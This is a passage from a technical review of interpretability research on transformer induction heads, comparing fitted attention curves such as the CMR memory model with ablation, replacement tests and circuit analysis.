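A curve can predict a head's attention on new prompts and still describe something that doesn't affect the model's output. The head may not matter, or it may matter for a reason the curve leaves out. Researchers test the first possibility by ablation, switching the head off and measuring how much worse the model performs. To test the second, they need to replace the head's attention weights with the fitted ones while keeping its value vectors.

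Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, rises to 3.20 when researchers switch a head off, and is 3.05 when they substitute the fitted pattern. The fit then recovers

(3.20 − 3.05) / (3.20 − 3.00) = 75 percent

of what the head contributes. If switching the head off had raised the loss only to 3.01, a loss of 3.01 with the fitted pattern would look excellent, but any harmless pattern would have done as well. A replacement test is therefore hard to interpret without an ablation to compare it with.

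### Removing the heads that CMR fits best

Li and colleagues ablated the 10 percent of heads with the smallest CMR distances in each model (about 14 heads in GPT-2 Small). For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads. They measured the effect on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text instead of repeated word lists. Their score for in-context learning is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The score is negative if the model predicts better with more preceding text, and it rises towards zero if an ablation impairs that ability.

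In most models, removing the CMR-like heads damaged in-context learning more than removing random heads did. The difference was clearest in models that started with good scores, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The Pythia models' scores were closer to zero even before any ablation. Li and colleagues suggest that Pythia is weaker at in-context learning or that its training data differed more from the test passages.

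They caution that other heads sometimes take over part of an ablated head's function, so ablation may understate the head's normal contribution. They also note that the ablated heads could matter because of some property other than their resemblance to human memory.

Many of these heads may simply be induction heads, which could explain the result. They also lie mostly in the middle and late layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. A sharper test would compare heads in the same layer with similar induction scores but different CMR distances.

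### Removing induction heads

Later ablation studies chose heads by their induction score (how much attention goes to the token after a match) rather than by how well a curve fitted them.

Mistry and colleagues gave their models 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability each model assigned to every list token coming next. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. They then ablated all heads with an induction score above 0.01, about 5 percent of the total, and the contiguity effect disappeared. Ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on FineWeb. Matching the layers makes this a better control than choosing heads at random.

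However, the ablation mainly removed a spike at lag +1 in the model's output. Mistry and colleagues fitted attention scores with an exponential that declines over several lags, and this ablation doesn't test whether the model uses any lag beyond the first.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their prompts, one token recurs several times, followed by different random tokens each time. They ablated the top 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads by induction score and measured the average probability of the tokens that had followed the repeated one. Ablating these heads lowered that probability more than ablating random heads did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads. The exceptions were Qwen with one head removed and Gemma with one or ten. The differences were tiny, with a median of 0.0035 percentage points.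 Two Mamba models, which have no attention heads, also favoured the tokens that had followed the repeated one, so this preference alone is not evidence of induction heads.

In a harder version, a different cue came before each occurrence of the repeated token. The prompt ended with one of the cues followed by the repeated token, and the model had to choose the correct continuation from five. Ablating induction heads often spread the probability over the wrong continuations. Ablating random heads usually had less effect, although removing 50 or 100 sometimes disrupted the choice too.

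A head that matches only the current token can't solve this task, because all five continuations match equally well. CMR can solve it, because the cue is still in the context. With both βs at 0.7 and γ_FT at 0, the right continuation has an activation of about 0.74 and the others about 0.49. But a head that matched pairs of tokens would make the same choice, so success on the task does not favour CMR over pair matching.

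In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the 500-token list, one base and one instruction-tuned model from each of four families. In the base version of Gemma, the token at lag +1 had a probability of 0.071. Ablating the top 20 induction heads lowered it only to 0.053, but ablating ten more lowered it to 0.002. Either the remaining heads could compensate until too few were left, or one of those ten was essential.

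Random heads were not a neutral control, because ablating 100 of them raised the probability at lag +1 in seven of the eight models. In base Llama, it rose from 0.0010 to 0.0093. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally make the model less likely to repeat the sequence. In base Gemma, the exception, the same ablation lowered the probability to 0.005. The results for more than 100 heads deserve little weight, because in three of the four base models, ablating 150 random heads gave the same probability as ablating 250, to five decimal places.

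They also tried a milder intervention that set all of a head's scores to their mean, so that the head attended evenly to every token but could still copy from them. The peak at lag +1 shrank again, though by less than when they removed the heads entirely. This is in effect a replacement test with a flat line as the fitted curve. The flat line did not preserve the full peak, so the model depends on where these heads attend.

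The clearest effects came from a task in which the models had to recall lists in order. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, with a copy after each of the first nine, and the model had to reproduce the tenth. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. For the other two families, the table gives the probability that the model follows one letter with the next one in the list.

| Model | No ablation | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
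|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads did more damage than removing 50 random heads in all four models. Removing 100 random heads also did severe damage, and in instruction-tuned Qwen it did more than removing 100 induction heads.

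Together, these studies are good evidence that models need induction heads to repeat a sequence. They provide no evidence about whether an exponential or a CMR curve describes what the models use, because a head with a high induction score could have a lag curve of almost any shape away from lag +1.

### Programs in place of heads

Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with their Python programs, starting with the head whose program overlapped most with its real attention and working down the ranking, so that more and more heads were replaced at once. They measured how much this raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on the same collection of children's stories they had used to write the programs.

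With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average, an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats. As one control, the researchers gave each head a random program from a different category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity then rose by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads replaced. As a second control, they set the output of the same heads to zero. This did less damage than the wrong programs, presumably because a head with no output is less disruptive than one that copies the wrong information.

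The wrong-category control is less informative than it looks because the real programs and the controls differ in quality of fit as well as in category. Each head's real program was the best in the library for that head, while its control was chosen at random from another category. The categories also failed the check Hayes and colleagues had set for whether average attention patterns were distinct across categories. A fairer control would give each head a program from another category that fits nearly as well as the real one.

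Setting heads to zero is the more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs worked better than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed, after which the programs did better. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads in the ranking are mostly attention sinks that the model can almost do without.

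This follows from the order of replacement. First-token programs fit strong sinks well, so ranking heads by overlap puts many of the least useful ones first. Another of their findings is that replacing a head degrades the model less when its program has a higher overlap, but part of that correlation could arise because the heads that are easiest to describe are also the easiest to remove. Starting with the heads whose removal degrades the model most would test the programs on the heads that matter most.

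On six multiple-choice benchmarks of science, common sense and causal reasoning, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting them, until about half of the heads were affected in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Below those shares, the benchmarks can't distinguish a faithful program from no head at all in these two models. This covers most of the range behind Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that their method captures almost the whole function of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads. They drew it because replacing that many heads did not significantly lower accuracy.

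The benchmark scores are also fairly imprecise. Each benchmark used 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. In some models, accuracy improved after a few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues say may resemble the benefit of pruning unneeded heads. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are therefore better evidence for the programs than the benchmark scores.

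### Translation models trained with fixed attention

Years earlier, in 2020, two groups built translation models whose attention was partly fixed to simple patterns before training. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) studied the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. They fixed seven of the eight heads in each layer to patterns such as "previous token", "next token" or "everything further left", and let the model learn the eighth. This model scored 30.61 on German-to-English translation, compared with 30.99 for a model with eight learned heads. With little training data, the fixed patterns raised the Vietnamese-to-English score from 26.15 to 29.16.

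In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) went further and fixed the weights of every head that attends within a sentence, in both halves of the model. Each head's weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one token, centred on the previous, current or next token. On a small English-to-German dataset, this model scored 30.3 and the standard one 30.0. Across eight translation tasks, it scored at most 1.2 points below the standard model. Also fixing the heads that connect the translation to the source sentence lowered scores by about 5 to 10 points.

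All the other weights can adapt to a fixed pattern during training, so these results don't imply that the learned heads in a standard translation model follow bell curves. You et al. found signs of this adaptation in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a model with four layers in each half, leaving out the feed-forward layers lowered the score by 1.8 points with learned attention and by 3.2 points with fixed attention.

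Raganato and colleagues trained a model with the eighth head fixed too, and its German-to-English translation scored 30.56, almost the same as with one learned head. But when they switched off the learned head in a model already trained with one, the score fell by 0.78 points. In a version with a shallower decoder, the half that writes the translation, it fell by 4.05. Switching the head off also made the models worse at choosing the right sense of ambiguous words. A model can therefore learn to do without a learned head, but a model that has trained with one may still rely on it.

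Training a model with a fixed attention pattern shows what a model can do with that pattern. To explain a trained head, researchers have to change only that head's attention and leave the rest of the model as it is.

### Substituting a fitted curve

The same test would work for CMR. A researcher would run the repeated word list and, at each word in the second pass, replace the head's scores at lags −5 to +5 with the fitted curve. The head's other scores and its values would stay the same. The change in the model's loss on the second pass would measure how much the substitution worsens its predictions.

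The published CMR fit has no additive constant, so the researcher would have to add one to put the fitted curve at the right height relative to the scores left in place. One option is the constant that keeps the head's average total attention to the eleven positions unchanged.

Even a curve that fits the scores very closely could get the attention wrong. Suppose a head's score is 7 points higher at lag +1 than anywhere else, and 150 other tokens share the lower score. The head gives the token at lag +1 about 88 percent of its attention. A CMR distance of 0.05, with the variance taken across lags, allows the fitted curve to be about 1.5 points too low at the peak if it is exact at the other ten lags. If nothing corrects the height, that token's share falls to about 62 percent. A substitution test would detect this error, which looks negligible when measured by CMR distance.

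Li and colleagues tested their CMR-like heads only by ablation, which they acknowledge can't isolate the role of the CMR-like pattern. Mistry and colleagues didn't substitute their fitted exponentials for the heads' attention patterns either. Among these studies, Bajaj and colleagues came closest to such a test by replacing the pattern with a flat line, which showed that the pattern matters but not which of its features do.

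The loss with CMR's curve would need to be compared with the loss from zeroing the head, which would show how much there is to recover, and the loss from substituting the head's own average scores at each lag, which would show how well a curve based on lag alone could be expected to do. It would be best to replace many heads together, because the remaining heads could otherwise compensate for errors in the fitted curve, just as they can for a missing head.

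The most informative comparison would move all the attention within the eleven positions to lag +1, as an ideal induction head would. If the transformer then predicts just as well, it does not rely on the gradual decline on either side of the peak, the part of the curve that CMR was meant to explain. That result seems likely for head 1 of layer 5 in GPT-2 Small, which already gives the token at lag +1 about 96 percent of its attention. Heads with flatter curves, whose weights at lags +2 and +3 are large enough to affect what they copy, would be a better test of CMR.

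## What does circuit analysis show that a fitted curve does not?

A fitted pattern could pass every replacement test without showing how the head computes its attention. In circuit analysis, researchers trace a head's queries and keys back to the earlier components that produced them, then change those components and observe the effect. For induction heads, they have found two circuits that work quite differently but can produce the same lag curve.

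### Two circuits with one curve

In the sequence "light, cat, table, water, light, cat, table, water", an induction head at the second "cat" (position 6) attends to "table" (position 3). The initial vector for "table" contains nothing about the word before it, so an earlier layer has to supply the link between "cat" and "table". It can do this through the induction head's keys or queries.

In K-composition, an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key. In a text with "cat table" followed later by another "cat", a previous-token head at "table" attends one place back and copies "cat" into the residual stream there. The later head's key for "table" then encodes "comes after cat", which matches the query from the second "cat".

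In Q-composition, an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's query. A duplicate-token head at the second "cat" attends to the first and copies its position, 2. The induction head turns this into a query for position 3, which matches the key for "table" because that key encodes the word's own position.

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Previous-token head at "table" | Duplicate-token head at the second "cat" |
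| What it copies | The word "cat" | The position 2 |
| Query at the second "cat" | "cat" | "position 3" |
| Key at "table" | "comes after cat" | "position 3" |

Both circuits produce a peak at lag +1, and they can also produce the same scores at other lags. Suppose the previous-token head gives 80 percent of its attention to the token one back, 15 percent to the one two back and 5 percent to the one three back, and a full match adds 10 points to the induction head's score. If we ignore layer normalisation, the scores at lags +1, +2 and +3 are 8, 1.5 and 0.5. A Q-composition circuit gives the same scores if its match between positions weakens at the same rate, so even a perfect fit to these scores could not identify the circuit.

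In the K-composition case, the decay length fitted to the induction head's attention describes the previous-token head. This offers a simple explanation for the gradual decline that looks like human recall. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token, and somewhat to the current token and the token two back. An induction head that reads that head's output should have peak scores at lag +1 and raised scores at lags 0 and +2.

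*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) provides evidence that a shift in the keys is enough. Ordinary one-layer transformers cannot form induction heads, because no earlier layer exists to supply the link. The researchers let each key mix with the one before it:

k(j) ← a · k(j) + (1 − a) · k(j − 1)

The model learned the value of a. With this change, a one-layer model showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that accompanies induction heads in larger models, while the ordinary one-layer model did not.

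### Telling the circuits apart

To tell the two circuits apart, a researcher has to change one side of the match and leave the other alone. On the example sequence, the researcher could replace the previous-token head's output at "table" with the output it would have produced if "table" had followed "door", and use the replacement only when computing the induction head's keys. Attention to "table" should collapse under K-composition and stay the same under Q-composition. The opposite test changes the position in the duplicate-token head's output from 2 to 3. Attention should then move to "water" under Q-composition and stay on "table" under K-composition.

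*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) made a key-side swap of this kind in a small model. It swapped the order information stored with two words in only one head's keys, and froze the part of the head that determines what it copies. The results supported its account of how the head chooses where to attend. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ran small networks twice to remove first-layer heads from only some of the inputs to the second layer. These removals were much easier to interpret than composition scores, which use only the weights to measure how strongly one head's output feeds another's keys, queries or values.

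One can also split the induction head's score into terms, one for each pair of components that contribute to the query and the key. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) does this to distinguish the two kinds of composition in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used a cruder test, ablating the strongest previous-token heads in three models. The table gives the percentage of tokens each model predicted correctly on a synthetic induction task.

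| Model | No ablation | 8 or 9 previous-token heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The contrast is clear in Pythia, but in OLMoE the random ablation also removed most of the ability, and all three models were poor at the task even before ablation. Ablating a previous-token head can change later queries as well as later keys, so the result is consistent with K-composition but does not establish it.

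*Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition in GPT-2 between head 11 of layer 4, the model's clearest previous-token head, and head 5 of layer 5, an induction head. GPT-2 could also use Q-composition, because its residual stream contains position vectors.

### Reading CMR as a circuit

Li and colleagues argue that CMR is formally a two-layer circuit with Q-composition. Their argument starts from the matrix M^FT, which stores each word with the context that preceded it. Multiplying it by the current word's vector gives

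M^FT f_k = Σ (f_i · f_k) t_{i−1}

This has the form of linear attention, in which dot products serve directly as weights, without a softmax. The query is the current word, the keys are the studied words and the values are their old contexts. The matrix therefore acts as a duplicate-token head, with context in the role of position. The other matrix has the same form:

M^TF t_k = Σ (t_{i−1} · t_k) f_i

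In the second step, the query is the updated context, the keys are the stored contexts and the values are the words. Li and colleagues classify the circuit as Q-composition because the first step's output enters the second step's query.

The algebra is right, but the label depends on γ_FT, the parameter that sets how much of a recalled word's input is its old context. When γ_FT is 0, the duplicate-token step contributes nothing. If both βs are also 1, CMR recalls the whole list in order, which gives the same curve as an ideal induction head. The query at the second "cat" is then just "cat", and the key stored with "table" is the word before it, also "cat". This is the match made in K-composition, with the running context acting as a previous-token head. When γ_FT is 1, the input is entirely retrieved old context, and the peak moves to lag 0. So the part of CMR that peaks at lag +1 is the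 part that resembles K-composition.

CMR also updates its context one word at a time, whereas each layer of a transformer processes all positions at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that deeper transformers may build up a similar context in the residual stream, but they have not tested this.

For the study phase, the difference is smaller than it looks. Ignoring the starting context, repeated updating gives

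t_i = β (f_i + ρ f_{i−1} + ρ² f_{i−2} + …)

A single head with exponentially decaying attention could write the same mixture, up to a scale factor, in one step. With β_enc at 0.7, its decay length would be about 3 tokens. Researchers could look for such a head among those that feed an induction head's keys, then narrow its attention to one token and check whether the induction head's forward tail disappears.

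The models that CMR fits are evidence against Q-composition as the general explanation. Elhage and colleagues note that an induction circuit that works with positions needs position vectors in the residual stream. Of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested, only GPT-2 adds such vectors. The others use rotary embeddings, and CMR describes their induction heads too. Earlier layers may rebuild some information about position, but K-composition is the simpler explanation for these heads, and the fit would not have distinguished it from Q-composition. Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR can serve as a mechanistic model of larger transformers.

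### Scores as sums of feature interactions

Composition describes which heads contribute to a score. A newer method describes what information they contribute. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call it QK attribution. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each token as a sum of features. Because a score is a dot product of a query and a key, it then becomes a sum over pairs of features, which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out in full:

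s = Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b (q_a · k_b) / √n + bias terms

Here z_a is the activity of feature a at the reading token, and q_a is the query it produces at unit strength. Likewise, z_b is the activity of feature b at the attended token, and k_b is the key it produces at unit strength. In practice there is also an error term for whatever the features don't capture.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two interactions raise the attention score. A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the query matches its counterpart in the key. The cross terms between these pairs are weak. If the two interactions added 3 and 2 points to the score, a lag curve would show only the total of 5.

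Kamath and colleagues tested a simpler version of the prompt, in which the model repeats "Sally" after "Aunt". They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", in heads that carried information between the two tokens. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

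In the same prompt, previous-token attention depends on what the words are. In the heads that move information from "Aunt" to "Sally", most of the score came from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key. A distance curve would show attention at distance 1 but not this dependence. However, Kamath and colleagues left positional effects for later work, so they do not establish how much of this attention would remain for other pairs of words.

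The method explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on the scores of every competing token, and finding which competitors matter still takes manual inspection. The sums can also be very long. With 50 active features at each token, one score has 2,500 terms. Friedman and colleagues warn that attention may depend on the balance of many positive and negative interactions, which no short rule describes well. The explanation also depends on the quality of the features. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the right answer, because error terms obscured the inputs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers an alternative that needs no existing set of features.

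### When a head is the wrong unit

All the fits so far describe whole heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split each weight matrix into many pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They train the pieces to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The model must also keep working when they remove the unneeded pieces, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage.

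Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Head 1 of layer 1 looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. But other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, and the same pair of pieces is responsible. One piece is in the query matrix and is active on 96.7 percent of tokens, and the other is in the key matrix and is active on 99.8 percent. In several heads, their combined contribution to the attention score is largest at short distances. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

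The same query piece also combines with a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair draws attention back to the last boundary in the text, over different ranges in different heads. Each head therefore mixes several behaviours, each of which is shared by several heads. Fitting one curve per head would describe the mixtures but could easily miss that the heads share a mechanism.

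A distance curve can still describe how one query piece and one key piece interact. Each piece has a fixed direction within a head, so the model's rotary embeddings make the pair's contribution an exact sum of cosines in distance, multiplied by how active the two pieces are. *TriAttention* needed tightly clustered queries and keys to get such a curve for a whole head, but the curve for a single pair doesn't depend on clustering.

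The heads that share the previous-token behaviour seem to copy largely different information, so the head may still be a sensible unit for the output half of the computation. It is unknown whether the same sharing occurs in models hundreds of times larger.

### Solving a task with almost any attention pattern

A more basic objection is that a model's attention may not reflect the task at all. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved this for two-layer transformers on the bracket-completion task in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. These models can solve the task in many ways besides the obvious one, which is to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

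A pair of brackets that has already closed no longer affects what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets should cancel. Wen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, this cancellation is essentially all the second layer has to achieve. For this to happen, the difference in score between an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every reading token. Even uniform attention meets this condition. In "( [ ]", it gives each bracket a third of the weight, so if the values for "[" and "]" are opposites, they cancel and only "(" remains. Later components can then determine that ")" must come next.

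Trained models' attention patterns also varied widely. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. All of their models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy. On one test string, the sum of squared differences between two models' attention patterns averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. This average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for each bracket's type and depth, so near-random patterns are not inevitable.

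The result limits what a fit can establish about how a model solves its task, but the fit can still describe the head accurately. A particular trained model may also depend on its own pattern, even if another model performs the task with a different one. Researchers should therefore repeat a fit on models trained from several starting points before treating the curve as characteristic of the task.

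Curves calculated from the weights can mislead too. Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers that compute different functions can share any one chosen weight matrix, so inspecting a single matrix can be misleading. They say their results do not contradict circuit-level work, which examines how the parts of one particular model connect.

### Do attention patterns count as mechanism?

Kadem and Zheng classify the analysis of attention weights as post-hoc explanation because it identifies correlations in a trained model without testing causation. They distinguish plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict the effects of interventions. CMR's resemblance to human memory makes it plausible but has no bearing on whether it is faithful.

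They also accept that the same analysis can generate hypotheses and form part of mechanistic work. Circuit researchers often use it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people, one of them twice, with the name that appears only once. To confirm which heads were induction heads, it scored their attention patterns on 100 random tokens repeated once. Li and colleagues fitted CMR on almost the same kind of prompt.

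One criterion Kadem and Zheng discuss is that an explanation should not change between models that compute the same function. Attention curves would fail this criterion for the bracket models, but circuits often would too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models of about a billion parameters on the two-names task and found that even the type of attention pattern that mattered causally differed between models.

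*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* suggests a more generous view of fitted curves by comparison with physics. Thermodynamics relates temperature, pressure and volume without following individual particles, and statistical physics later connected these quantities to the particles' behavior. Likewise, a lag curve can be a true and useful description of a head without describing the head's parts. It becomes mechanistic when its parameters correspond to something inside the model that researchers can change with a predictable effect. GPT-2's positional kernels come close to this because they follow from particular weights, but nobody has yet identified what β_enc corresponds to in any head.

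### What each approach costs and covers

| | Curve fitting | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every head, on one kind of prompt | Usually a few heads or behaviours |
| Labour | Little, once the prompt and curve are chosen | Considerable, to label features and design interventions |
| Computing | Mostly running the model | Often also training autoencoders or decomposing weights |
| Numerical prediction | A value at every lag or distance | Mostly the direction of a change |
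| What would refute it | Wrong values at new lags or in new word orders | An intervention without the predicted effect |

Li and colleagues fitted curves to models with up to 12 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Measuring induction scores took less than a minute for GPT-2 Small and 205 minutes for all the saved copies of the largest Pythia model.

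Circuit methods can cover a whole model if researchers accept less detail. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) roughly describes each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, based on manual inspection of the head's ten most relevant features. It does not estimate how much attention a head gives at any lag.

### From a regularity to its cause

The two approaches work best in sequence, with a fit to find and measure a regularity and then circuit analysis to look for its cause. For example, the essay *'Recency bias' in an induction head* averages the attention of an induction head in a two-layer model over random tokens and finds that the head favours recent ones. Removing the position embeddings, the most obvious possible cause, does not eliminate this trend, and neither does removing almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads.

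The proposed cause is a side effect of averaging in the first layer. Most heads there average the values of many earlier tokens, and an average of unrelated vectors shrinks as it includes more of them. Later tokens therefore carry a smaller average than earlier ones, which changes their keys.

A fit can test this explanation. The average of unrelated vectors of equal length shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, from 0.71 of one vector's length for two tokens to 0.14 for 50 and 0.04 for 500. If scores change in proportion to that length, the recency curve should rise quickly at first and then flatten. But Mistry and colleagues described the trend in GPT-2 Small on lists of 500 tokens with a straight line. If a line fits better than a flattening curve, GPT-2's recency slope must have at least one other cause.

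Head 1 of layer 5 in GPT-2 Small, the original example for CMR, is the more important case. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found that this head specialises in matches of two or more tokens. The researchers took real examples in which the current token and the preceding token had both appeared earlier, then replaced the preceding token with a random one. The head's average attention to the expected next token fell from 0.55 to 0.05. After the same change, head 5 of that layer, also an induction head, still had an average of 0.43.

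Li and colleagues' prompt could not reveal this difference because almost every word in its second pass follows the same words as in the first, so both heads have the long match they need.

The finding is compatible with CMR, in which the previous word is still part of the context. With both βs at 0.7 and γ_FT at 0, losing the second of two matching words lowers the activation from 0.74 to 0.49. The head's attention fell by the equivalent of about 3 points in score, which CMR would reproduce with an inverse temperature of about 13. But K-composition can explain the finding just as well, if earlier heads copy the last two words into the keys.

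Replacing words further back would help distinguish these explanations. Under CMR at the same settings, the current word and the three before it should contribute 0.49, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07 to the activation. In a circuit that copies only two words, replacing the third word back would have no effect. Researchers could then trace which earlier heads supply each contribution and cut those connections one at a time.
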